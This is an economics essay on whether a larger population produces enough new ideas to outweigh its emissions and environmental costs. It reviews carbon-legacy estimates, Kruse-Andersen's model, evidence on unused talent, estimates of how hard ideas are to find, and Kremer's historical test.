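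The model also leaves out any gain in ideas from a larger population. That is reasonable for a single country, which can use ideas from elsewhere, but it means we can't apply the result to the whole world, and Casey and Galor don't claim that we can. They think population policy is very unlikely to be the main way of cutting emissions, since many of the largest emitters already have slow population growth.

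### A child's carbon legacy

The most famous estimate in this debate is that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In *The climate mitigation gap*, Wynes and Nicholas (2017) compared this with 2.4 tonnes a year for living without a car and 0.8 for a plant-based diet. They took the 58.6-tonne figure from Murtaugh and Schlax's *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009).

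Murtaugh and Schlax held each parent responsible for half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on until the family line died out. They simulated 10,000 family lines at a time, using UN projections in which fertility in every country converges to 1.85 births per woman by 2050. The results depend heavily on future emissions per person.

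| Future emissions per person in the United States | CO₂ added per child |
|---|---|
| Fall to 0.5 tonnes a year by 2100, then stay there | 562 tonnes |
| Stay at the 2005 level of about 20 tonnes a year forever | 9,441 tonnes |
| Rise by half by 2100, then stay there | 12,730 tonnes |

The figure of 58.6 tonnes a year is the average of the middle scenario's results for the United States, Russia and Japan, after dividing each by the parent's life expectancy. It therefore spreads centuries of descendants' emissions over one parent's lifetime. The same calculation with the lowest scenario gives about 4.6 tonnes a year, which is less than a tenth as much but still more than giving up a car saves.

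Brandstedt (2018), in *Reproductive choices and climate change*, questions the conclusion, and a comment written with Philippe van Basshuysen objects that the method counts the same emissions several times. It assigns all of a child's emissions to the parents together, all of them again to the four grandparents, and presumably all of them to the child too. The comment also criticizes the method for not including a scenario where the world reaches net-zero emissions. Pont (2024), in *How Much CO2 is a Child*, redid the calculation with newer long-term emissions scenarios and with emissions that vary by age. For developed countries, Pont found that a child's emissions legacy was much smaller, and comparable to that of other individual choices.

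Murtaugh himself told Oregon State University that the results hold "if you accept our method of accounting". Whether an extra person does more harm than good depends on the total effect of adding that person, not on which ancestor is to blame. For estimating that effect, the carbon legacy has a different flaw. It includes centuries of descendants' emissions but none of their ideas, and a consistent estimate would include both.

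The studies also weaken the claim that each person's harm is certain. An extra American child almost certainly adds some carbon dioxide, but the table's highest estimate of the amount is more than twenty times its lowest.

### Kruse-Andersen's model

Kruse-Andersen accounts for both the emissions and the ideas that extra people produce. In the LSE Business Review, he gives the example of a world with only 8 million people. Climate change would hardly matter there, but it is hard to imagine those people inventing most of our technology.

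In his model, firms make consumer goods from clean and dirty inputs, and only the dirty ones pollute. The neo-Malthusian effect is that, with technology unchanged, 1% more people produce 1% more of everything, so emissions rise by 1%.

A fixed 2% of workers do research, so 1% more people also means 1% more researchers. They work on clean or dirty technology, whichever will earn them more, and governments can change which one that is. Suppose a government gets all of them to work on clean technology. Clean inputs become cheaper and firms use them in place of dirty ones, which is the Simon effect at its strongest. Its size depends on three numbers:

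- ε is how readily firms switch between clean and dirty inputs when their relative price changes. His estimate is about 1.62.
- ψ is the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more clean technologies. He sets it at 0.75.
- φ is how quickly clean discoveries become harder to make as their number grows. His estimate is about 0.49.

If population grows at n% a year, the number of clean technologies eventually grows at n/φ%, for the same reason that productivity grew at (λ/β)n% in the idea production function. Each 1% rise in the number of clean technologies lowers emissions per person by (ε − 1)ψ%, or about 0.46%. Putting these together gives

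growth rate of emissions ≈ n × [1 − (ε − 1)ψ/φ]

By his estimates, population growth of 1% a year would make emissions grow by about 0.05% a year in the long run, even if every researcher worked on clean technology. The extra people's ideas would offset about 95% of the neo-Malthusian effect, the rise in emissions from having more people.

The result follows from an assumption about knowledge spillovers, meaning how much past discoveries help researchers make new ones. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The environment and directed technical change*, assumed very strong spillovers. Researchers in their model all work on whichever technology is ahead, so a temporary subsidy that puts clean technology ahead can solve the environmental problem permanently. Kruse-Andersen objects that people have always developed both clean and dirty technology. Since 1890, emissions per dollar of output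 have fallen while emissions per person have risen, and research on only one kind of technology could not have produced both trends.

To match this history, he assumes weaker spillovers, so that discoveries get harder fast enough for φ to exceed (ε − 1)ψ. The same condition makes the bracket positive. So once he rules out a world where all research goes to one technology, the model has to find that extra people harm the environment more than their ideas repair. His data support the assumption indirectly, but he hasn't measured the two effects separately to see which is larger.

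The margin is also thin. If ε were 1.66 instead of 1.62 and nothing else changed, extra people's ideas would repair more environmental harm than those people cause. He also considers a version in which discoveries in dirty technology help clean research and vice versa. In that version, both kinds of research might continue and the ideas might outweigh the harm, but he leaves open whether the values this requires are realistic.

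The formula also assumes that population grows forever. If population levels off at any size, permanent research into clean technology eventually brings emissions down towards zero. The same equations imply that a population that was always 12% larger would end up emitting only about 0.6% more. The better argument for Kruse-Andersen's side is that extra people pollute long before their ideas offset the damage, and part of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the air for centuries.

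### Why a tax succeeds where a subsidy fails

A research subsidy changes what people invent but gives firms no additional reason to stop using the dirty technology they already have. A pollution tax makes clean research more profitable and also makes firms switch to existing clean inputs straight away. When the population is growing, the tax has to keep rising relative to the price of dirty inputs, because a tax that is a constant share of that price lowers emissions once without changing how fast they grow.

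Kruse-Andersen simulated the years from 2015 to 2100 to see how much this matters. He treated carbon dioxide levels of 425–520 parts per million as consistent with the Paris Agreement's two-degree warming limit.

| Policy | Population | CO₂ in 2100, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | UN medium projection | just over 630 |
| Subsidy that makes all research clean | UN medium projection | 546 |
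| Subsidy that makes all research clean | Constant from 2015 | 522 |
| Tax chosen to reach 500 | UN medium projection | 500 |

Redirecting research lowers the concentration by more than 80 parts per million, and also stopping population growth lowers it by another 24. The tax does better than both together and never reduces consumption by more than 0.5% relative to no policy. The low, medium and high population projections also give similar concentrations for about fifty years, because most of the workers of that period have already been born. In *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, Kuruc (2026) gives timing as the main reason to expect little help from falling birth rates.

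A larger population makes the climate worse in these simulations, but it still makes people better off. Kruse-Andersen considers a planner who cares about average welfare and another who cares about total welfare, and neither would choose slower population growth. The extra ideas raise consumption per person by more than the extra warming lowers it. His model therefore supports Simon on the broader question of whether the ideas are worth the damage.

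That support is limited, because carbon dioxide is the only environmental harm in the model. It leaves out the loss of forests, fish and wild species, which is central to Daly's and Dasgupta's arguments. The model also treats the world as a single economy where every extra person adds equally to research. The UN projection that Kruse-Andersen used placed 3.2 billion of the next 3.6 billion people in Africa, where very little of the world's research takes place. He suspects that slower population growth there would lead to a smaller loss of ideas than his model implies, though it would also prevent fewer emissions.

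## The case for using the talent already alive

Kruse-Andersen's model fixes the share of workers who do research at 2%, so the only way to get more researchers is to have more people. A third group of writers would rather raise that share. They argue that most people who could make discoveries never get the chance, and that giving them that chance would produce ideas sooner than extra births would, and with less pollution.

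Several readers replied to Crawford's essay in favour of an ever-larger population by arguing that existing talent is wasted. One thought that the world uses at most 1% of the potential of its living geniuses, and that using them better could improve everything a hundredfold. Another complained that scientists waste time on paperwork, that journals put articles behind paywalls, and that many clever people do pointless jobs because the pay is good.

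The 1% figure is a guess, with no data behind it. In the idea production function, with the values used earlier (λ = 1 and β = 3.1), a hundred times as much research would eventually make people about 4.4 times as productive, not a hundred times. If the world already uses half of its talent, using the rest would raise productivity by only 25%.

Crawford replied that he also wants better schools and scientific institutions, and that his critics had ignored what he wrote about larger markets and specialized niches. His complaint is partly fair, but having more educated people would also mean more customers for new inventions.

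*Population and big innovations*, a post on Seth's Blog, makes a weaker argument, that Nobel prizes and patents per person don't correlate with population density. Crawford's claim is about total population rather than density.

The world could certainly have more researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts their number at under 10 million, counting part-timers as fractions, which is one or two people in every thousand. But we can't infer from this figure how many of the others would be good at research. For that we need evidence about particular people.

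### Who becomes an inventor in the United States

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked US patent records from 1996 to 2014 with tax returns and identified 1.2 million inventors, defined as people named on a patent or patent application. They also knew the parents' income for 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984. Among this group, about 8 in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families had become inventors by 2014, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half of families.

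Bell and colleagues found that mathematics scores at age eight or nine explain slightly less than a third of the gap in invention rates between the richest fifth of children and the rest. Among about 430,000 children from New York City's public schools, 1.93 per 1,000 of those in the top fifth by family income became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the others. When the researchers gave more weight to high scorers in the lower-income group, so that both groups had the same spread of scores, that group's rate rose to 0.96 per 1,000.

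Test scores at 13 or 14 explain about half of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children. Later scores may explain more than early ones because poorer children fall behind during their school years, or because tests measure ability better in older children. Bell and colleagues accept that scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Early scores explain almost none of the gap between boys and girls.

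Bell and colleagues' best evidence that upbringing matters comes from what people invent. The US patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes, such as amplifiers and antennas. Among the children of inventors, nearly 1 in 1,000 patent in their father's class, but fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patent in the most closely related one. Inherited talent is unlikely to be so specific that it helps with amplifiers but not antennas. Where people grow up has a similar effect. Boston residents raised in Silicon Valley patent unusually often in computing, while those raised in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, do so in that field. Girls are more likely to become inventors if they grow up around female inventors, but male inventors have no such effect on them. Bell and colleagues estimate that if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones, the gender gap in invention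 would halve.

This "exposure" could include know-how, ambition, or an internship arranged by a neighbour. Know-how and ambition add to the number of capable inventors, but if the internship would otherwise have gone to someone else, the world may gain nothing.

In their most quoted figure, Bell and colleagues estimate that the number of American inventors would quadruple if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. They divide that group's rate by the national average, which gives 4.06. The result is better treated as a ceiling than a forecast, because it assumes that all of the gap can be closed, including the part that early test scores explain, and that four times as many inventors would find laboratories and employers. Patents are also a rough measure of useful ideas.

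The effect on the world's ideas would be smaller still, because the estimate covers only one country. If the United States had a fifth of the world's effective researchers, for example, quadrupling its number would raise the world total by 60% and long-run productivity by about 16%.

The amount of innovation lost also depends on how good the missing inventors would have been. Economists often model discrimination as a tax on entering a career, which deters people who would have gained little from entering but not future stars. The women and poorer children who do become inventors should then be better than average, because the less talented were deterred. But Bell and colleagues find that these inventors' patents are cited about as often as anyone else's. They infer that potential stars are missing too, because many talented children never meet an inventor and so never think of becoming one.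 They acknowledge that the same obstacles may instead keep holding people back after they enter the field, hiding their greater ability.

### Olympiad mathematicians from poorer countries

*The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere*, a post on the Progress Forum, extends the argument about missing inventors to the billions of people in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The best direct evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points.

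In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Even within this elite, scores predicted later success surprisingly well. A gold medallist who earned a mathematics doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as a typical doctoral graduate of a top-ten department.

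Among participants with equal scores, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They also published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations from other mathematicians.

Some participants from poorer countries may have done equally valuable work outside mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the medallists' jobs online and found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry posts, but they can't rule it out. Participants from poorer countries may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would mean less underlying ability. Agarwal and Gaule can't rule this out either, but they think it unlikely because richer countries have better training camps and materials.

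If all participants had produced as much as those from rich countries with the same score, the group would have published only about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. But these teenagers had already found a teacher, entered a national contest and made the team. The larger loss is probably among children who never got that far. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals in the sample.

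That last comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because each country can send at most six people. China and India together have over a third of the world's population but can send only twelve. Talented teenagers who just miss those teams don't appear in the data, though some of them surely become mathematicians.

Agarwal and Gaule don't estimate what it would cost to use this talent. They suggest that fellowships for exceptional students would be fairly cheap, but that improving whole university systems might be expensive. If the number of university posts stays the same, more mathematicians from poor countries could also displace some from rich ones, as Soviet mathematicians displaced some Americans when they arrived in the United States after 1991.

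### Doctors and lawyers

Barriers unrelated to talent keep people out of many jobs besides research. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960, but 62% by 2010. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) estimated what this change did for the economy. They assumed that women and black men have the same spread of innate talents as white men, then used data on jobs and wages to infer the size of the barriers each group faced in getting an education and at work.

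"The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth" estimates that falling barriers to education and jobs explain between 20% and 40% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010, depending on what is assumed about how people choose occupations. A large part of this came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. In the paper's main model, lower barriers account for about 42% of the growth in output per person, 33% once the value of work at home is included, and 24% of the growth in output per worker. Better access to education and training mattered much more than fairer treatment by employers.

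Removing every remaining barrier would have raised American output in 2010 by only another 9.9%. This is the best evidence that gains from using talent better eventually run out. But raising productivity by 9.9% through population growth would take about 34% more people worldwide, or 2.8 billion, if the elasticity of productivity with respect to population is 1/3.1.

An American who becomes a doctor instead of a secretary mainly benefits other Americans, whereas a new idea can benefit everyone. Hsieh and colleagues also treat technological progress as given, so their 9.9% figure excludes any discoveries people would make in jobs that better suit their talents.

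### Why the share and the population multiply

The standard model makes it possible to compare more opportunity with more births directly. In the long run, with s the share of people who do research and N the number of people,

productivity is proportional to (s × N)^(λ/β)

Only the product of s and N matters, so a 10% rise in either has the same effect on productivity. Quadrupling the number of effective researchers (researchers weighted by ability) multiplies productivity by 4^(1/3.1), or about 1.56. The table compares three ways to do this, starting from 10 million researchers. The last column assumes emissions intensity stays the same.

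| | People | Researchers | Productivity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.25 billion | 10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four times the share in research | 8.25 billion | 40 million | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Twice the share and twice the people | 16.5 billion | 40 million | 1.56 | 3.13 |
| Four times the people | 33 billion | 40 million | 1.56 | 6.26 |

Raising the share is much cleaner, but it still increases emissions because richer people produce and consume more. Emissions intensity would have to fall by 36% to cancel the increase, compared with 84% if the population quadrupled. The model also leaves out the strain that 33 billion people would put on land.

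At today's share, the extra billion people in the original question would include about 1.2 million researchers, who account for the eventual 3.7% gain in productivity calculated earlier. Finding the same number of equally able researchers among the 8.25 billion people already alive would raise productivity by as much, but emissions would rise by about 4% instead of 16%.

Moving people into research would reduce other output only slightly. Even with 40 million researchers, fewer than 1 person in 200 would work in research. Training and equipping them would cost more than the output lost from their previous work, but educating an extra billion children would also cost money.

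Jones can easily imagine the number of researchers tripling or even growing sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which by his estimates would make incomes 44% or 91% higher in the long run. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Jones (2023) notes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that Tsinghua University in Beijing already produced more of the most-cited papers in science, technology and mathematics between 2013 and 2016 than any other university.

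Developing the talent of people already alive is also faster than raising the birth rate, though not always by much. Inventors most often get their highest-impact patents in their mid-forties, according to Bell and colleagues. A baby born now would reach that age around 2071 and a twenty-year-old around 2051. But the influences Bell and colleagues study work during childhood, and a programme for ten-year-olds would produce results only a decade sooner than extra births. Bakhtizin (2026), in *As populations fall, nations that can tap human potential will succeed*, adds that countries should train engineers and scientists while their working-age generations are still large.

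### How long better use of talent could replace births

Neither schooling nor the share of people in research can keep rising forever, and such temporary gains have provided most of America's growth since the 1950s. Jones attributes 0.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth to more intensive research, 0.5 to more education and 0.3 to a better allocation of talent. Americans' years of education have already nearly stopped rising.

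Wider opportunity would raise productivity once and then stop adding to its growth, which is a strong objection to the idea that it can keep growth going forever. But the objection gives little reason to prefer an extra billion people, because the same limit applies to them. Only a population that grows without end avoids it, and almost nobody expects or wants that.

The objection matters more if the population shrinks. Suppose it falls by 1% a year and the share of people working in research quadruples at once. The number of researchers would stay above today's for almost 140 years. Under the equation used earlier, productivity would level off at about 2.3 times today's level, instead of 1.6 times with the present share. For about 390 years, it would stay higher than in a world with a constant population and today's share of researchers. Better use of talent can't keep productivity growing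 indefinitely if the population never stops falling, but it could give the world several centuries to stabilize the population.

Artificial intelligence could supply research labour without more births or schooling. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do, to delay this. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. Jones observes that humans must still decide which hypothesis to test, and he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) takes the forecast in its title from his essay. Even that cautious forecast weakens the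 case for births as a source of ideas, because a child born today would start doing research in about 25 years, when AI's effects on growth may no longer be modest. It does somewhat less damage to the case for training more scientists, because today's students will start sooner.

### Whether governments could do it, and whether they must choose

One of Crawford's critics conceded that schools and scientific institutions may be so hard to reform that population growth is the most likely way to get more research. Progress can be slow. The share of American inventors who are women has risen by about 0.27 percentage points with each birth year, and at that rate Bell and colleagues expect parity in another 118 years. They also didn't test any programme for exposing children to invention, so their results don't show what a given amount of money would achieve.

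But raising birth rates is also hard, as Singapore has found. Hsieh and colleagues, by contrast, document an enormous fall in barriers within fifty years in a large country. There may also be a lot left to gain. Jones cites an estimate by the economist Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing the barriers to women inventors could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century, making incomes up to 35% higher by the end of that period.

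Crawford is right that nobody has to choose between the two. A country can improve its schools and also make it easier to have children. Because s and N multiply, success at one makes gains in the other worth more in absolute terms. The policies can still interfere with each other. Parents with more children have less time and money for each, as in Casey and Galor's model of Nigeria. A mother who leaves a laboratory to raise a family lowers s while raising N, though good childcare would ease that conflict.

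Unused talent also reduces what an extra birth contributes now. At the world's present share of researchers, a million births eventually yield about 1,200 researchers, and at four times that share they would yield 4,800. The difference is larger where opportunities are scarcest, and much future population growth will be in countries such as Niger and Somalia. If the extra billion people had a tenth of the average chance of doing research, they would raise the world's productivity by about 0.4%. Giving them the average chance would increase that gain to 3.7% with no more births.

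## How fast the returns to additional researchers fall

The estimate of a 3.7% gain from an extra billion people depends on the assumptions that λ = 1 and β = 3.1. A sceptic may doubt even that gain, because about ten million researchers are already at work and it isn't obvious what another million would discover that the existing ones would miss.

This objection could mean that researchers repeat each other's work (λ below 1), that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out (β above 0), or that a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, so ordinary researchers hardly matter. Duplication and increasing difficulty reduce what extra births contribute, but the concentration of discovery in a few people mostly doesn't.

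### Where β = 3.1 comes from

The usual estimate of β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They set λ to 1 in the idea production function and divided both sides by the number of researchers:

growth rate of A ÷ number of researchers = α × A^(−β)

They call the left-hand side research productivity. If ideas were not getting harder to find, β would be zero and research productivity would stay constant. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so money spent on a laboratory's microscopes counts as the number of scientists it could have hired. β is the yearly percentage fall in research productivity divided by the yearly percentage rise in A.

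| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Transistors per computer chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| New drugs approved per year | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% | – |

Bloom and colleagues also looked at cancer research, where each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

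Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is tiny for chips because they improved so much. Growing at 35% a year, the number of transistors per chip rose about 400,000-fold, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose only 18-fold. US productivity only roughly tripled, while the number of researchers needed for a given growth rate rose 41-fold. The economy-wide figure is the relevant one for living standards, since people need food, housing and medical care as well as chips.

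Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this evidence alongside other work on research productivity. Cotton is an exception to the decline in Bloom and colleagues' data, where its research productivity rose slightly if research on crop protection counts as well as research on seeds.

The 3.1 estimate of β compares American growth with American research, even though Americans also use ideas from Germany, Japan and China. The true β for the world is higher than 3.1 if research in the rest of the world grew faster than in the United States, and lower if it grew more slowly.

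### Bushels or percentages

People also disagree about what it means for ideas to get harder to find, as an essay published by the OECD explains. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from about 100 bushels to 150. The growth rate therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would conclude from the slower growth rate that ideas got harder to find, but someone who measures progress in bushels would disagree because the yearly gain stayed the same.

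The equation fits both descriptions. If a constant number of researchers adds a constant number of bushels, β is 1. If β were 1 for the whole economy, doubling the population would eventually double productivity, a far larger effect than 25%. Knowing that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore of little use in estimating the value of extra people unless we also know how much harder.

The estimate of β for corn also depends heavily on which research is counted. It is about 1 when the denominator includes all agricultural research. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 counts only research on seeds, which grew enormously over similar years. Adding research on crop protection lowers the estimate to 4.5.

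### Why discoveries might get harder

In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) proposed an explanation he calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. He found that the age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, that their teams were growing by about 17% per decade, and that they were switching fields less often. He later found that the age at which great inventors and Nobel laureates began their productive careers rose from about 23 at the start of the twentieth century to about 31 by its end.

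Longer training leaves fewer years for research unless people also retire later, so each researcher contributes less over a career. It also lengthens the wait between a person's birth and any discovery they make. But these trends are weaker evidence about the size of β than about its sign, because people also start work later for reasons unrelated to the frontier of knowledge, such as universities requiring more qualifications.

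### A challenge from patent records

The most serious recent criticism of Bloom and colleagues is that they observed economic growth and assumed it moves one-for-one with the growth of ideas, which they never observed. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by linking US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

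One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar had risen since the 1970s. The result reverses when only publicly listed companies are counted, as in some earlier research, because those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Citations per research dollar and the number of breakthrough patents also rose, so firms weren't simply patenting more trivial things.

The link between patents and growth also held up. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But growth unrelated to a firm's own patents slowed. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less between firms, perhaps because very large companies keep competitors from using them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have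 become harder to sell.

If these objections are right, Bloom and colleagues attribute a slowdown with other causes to ideas getting harder to find, and the true β is below 3.1. An extra researcher would then be worth more in the long run than the standard calculation implies.

I would not lower β much on this evidence, though. Many ideas never become patents, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the unpatented ones may be getting scarcer. More importantly, β concerns percentage growth in productivity. A firm can produce more patents per dollar every year while each patent adds a smaller percentage to existing knowledge. Fort and colleagues similarly note that their estimates predict more patents per year from more research, but not a faster growth rate.

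### Whether researchers repeat each other

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US Patent Office. Without one of them, the telephone would still have arrived at about the same time. If such cases are common, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many discoveries.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, points out that researchers who are alive at the same time can collaborate as well as duplicate each other's work, and that collaboration could push λ above 1. He suspects that collaboration matters more in small populations and duplication in large ones, but says it is unclear which dominates at today's population size. Most economists who put numbers into these models choose a λ of 1 or less.

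Fort and colleagues found that firms' research spending yielded a higher return in patents even as total research spending tripled. A firm that doubled its research spending obtained about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. This is partial evidence against Ridley's suspicion that additional researchers add almost nothing in a large population, since the return should then have fallen.

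These figures are for individual firms, so they don't estimate λ for the world. A firm that doubles its budget may run out of good projects, whereas new researchers elsewhere could start different ones. But counting patents firm by firm misses cases where two firms race to the same discovery. The estimates also aren't causal, since a firm may spend more on research because it already has a promising idea.

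### Rare talent, extra births and extra research posts

Scientific output is extremely unequal. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that about 60% of the authors in an index of chemistry papers had published only one. John Ioannidis and colleagues reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of scientists had published in every year from 1996 to 2011, but that this group was named on 87% of the papers with more than a thousand citations. The 87% figure exaggerates their personal contribution, because heads of large laboratories put their names on work that others mostly did.

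Even if only one person in a million ever discovered anything, extra births would still raise the number of discoverers in proportion to the population, as in Crawford's argument about geniuses. The typical birth would add nothing, and the benefit of any one birth would be harder to predict, but its expected value would be the same as if everyone contributed equally.

Concentration matters much more for an extra research post than for an extra birth. An extra birth is roughly a draw from the whole distribution of talent, including its top, whereas an extra post in a population of fixed size goes to someone who would otherwise have done something else. If the best people are already in research, that person will be less suited to it than existing researchers.

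Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has ten million researchers and the best 1% of them make half of all discoveries. If the population grew by a billion and the same share worked in research, there would be 1.2 million more researchers, including about 12,000 as productive as today's best 1%, and discoveries would rise by 12%. If governments instead created 1.2 million research posts for people already alive, and filled them with people half as productive as the other 99% of today's researchers, discoveries would rise by only about 3%.

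The example assumes that the best people are already in research, which the evidence on lost inventors contradicts. A programme that finds talented children could do far better than 3%, but paying for more posts may not.

The same distinction affects β. Much of the past growth in American research came from a rising share of workers doing research, not from a rising population. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who show that output per researcher falls temporarily when less suited people move into research. This can make research look harder than it is. For example, if the ability-adjusted number of researchers grew by 3% a year instead of 4.3%, Bloom and colleagues' method would give a β of about 2.3, and doubling the population would raise productivity by 35%. Their method already corrects for some of this by using wages, since laboratories pay weaker researchers less, but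 pay only roughly predicts who will make discoveries.

Poor schooling keeps many gifted children out of research, so extra births don't always add research talent in proportion to their number. If the number of research posts doesn't grow with the population, extra births increase competition for those posts, which raises the average ability of researchers but not their number.

So it matters where the extra births happen. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares a shrinking world population with one in which no country's fertility falls below replacement. The extra people in the second scenario live disproportionately in high-income regions and in China, whose population in 2100 is more than twice as large as in the first. Sub-Saharan Africa's population is almost the same in both scenarios until 2100, because its fertility is mostly above replacement already.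 It is therefore fair to assume that the extra people in this comparison would get decent schooling, though it would not be if the extra billion came from slower fertility decline in Niger.

### How much the answer changes

Budolfson and colleagues use λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and also test a more cautious β of 4.5 in case ideas are harder to find. Productivity in their main model grows nearly sixfold by 2200 with a β of 3.1, but only doubles with a β of 4.5. They think the literature supports a population–productivity elasticity of at least 0.3, but a β of 4.5 implies 0.22.

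The table gives the long-run effects for several values, starting from eight billion people with an average output of $15,000 each. The last column is the eventual total gain to everyone else from permanently increasing the population by one person. It equals the elasticity times average output.

| λ | β | Elasticity | Gain from doubling the population | Gain from a billion more people | Yearly gain to others per extra person |
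|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 25% | 3.9% | $4,800 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 0.24 | 18% | 2.9% | $3,600 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 17% | 2.7% | $3,300 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.17 | 12% | 2.0% | $2,500 |

In the first row of the table, one more person raises each person's income by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year, which is very little, as the sceptic says. Because ideas are non-rival, eight billion people receive that gain, and the total is nearly a third of an average income.

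The second row is probably too pessimistic. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 by assuming no duplication. If researchers had been repeating each other's work, that would explain part of the fall in research productivity, and difficulty would explain less of it. With λ = 0.75, the same American data give a β of about 2.4, and doubling the population raises productivity by 24%, almost as much as in the first row. The historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β much better than they constrain either number.

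None of these values makes the benefit zero, so the answer depends on how large the environmental costs are. With emissions at the 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year used earlier, an extra person adds 4.5 tonnes a year directly and roughly one more tonne by making everyone else richer. If emissions were the only cost, each tonne would have to do about $810 of damage to cancel the eventual gain from ideas in the first row, or $480 in the last. These thresholds are too high for the early decades, when the emissions have begun but few of the ideas have arrived, and they leave out damage to land and wildlife.

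Better measurements could narrow the range. When a government suddenly increases funding for one field, economists could estimate how much duplication there is by counting the discoveries of every team in that field, including teams that got no extra money. Estimates of β would improve if they compared the number of researchers worldwide, weighted by ability, with direct measures of progress such as years of life saved. It may matter most to know what share of the children born in each country become researchers, since an extra billion people with little chance of doing research would add far less than even the last row of the table suggests.

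## What history shows about population size and innovation

Economists calculated the gains in the last table from equations fitted to a few decades of mostly American data, and we can check them against history. If more people produce more ideas, large populations should have advanced faster than small ones, at least where they couldn't borrow ideas from each other. Most modern societies can, so some of the best tests involve people who lived thousands of years ago.

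### World population since the Stone Age

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested whether larger populations innovate faster, using the whole of human history. He followed Malthus in assuming that, for most of history, better technology let more people survive but left them about as poor as before. If additional people also make additional inventions, population growth should accelerate. A world with twice as many people would invent twice as fast, so its population should grow at twice the percentage rate. If the pace of invention didn't depend on population size, neither would the growth rate.

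| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | about 1 million | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 0.037% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.073% |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3 billion | 2.0% |

Across 37 periods, the population grew about half a percentage point faster per year for each additional billion people. This pattern broke down in the late twentieth century, when richer parents chose smaller families, as a fuller version of Kremer's model predicts.

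The acceleration in population growth is hard to doubt. At a growth rate of 0.037% a year, a single couple would have 4 million descendants after only about 39,000 years, and humans had existed for much longer than that by 10,000 BC.

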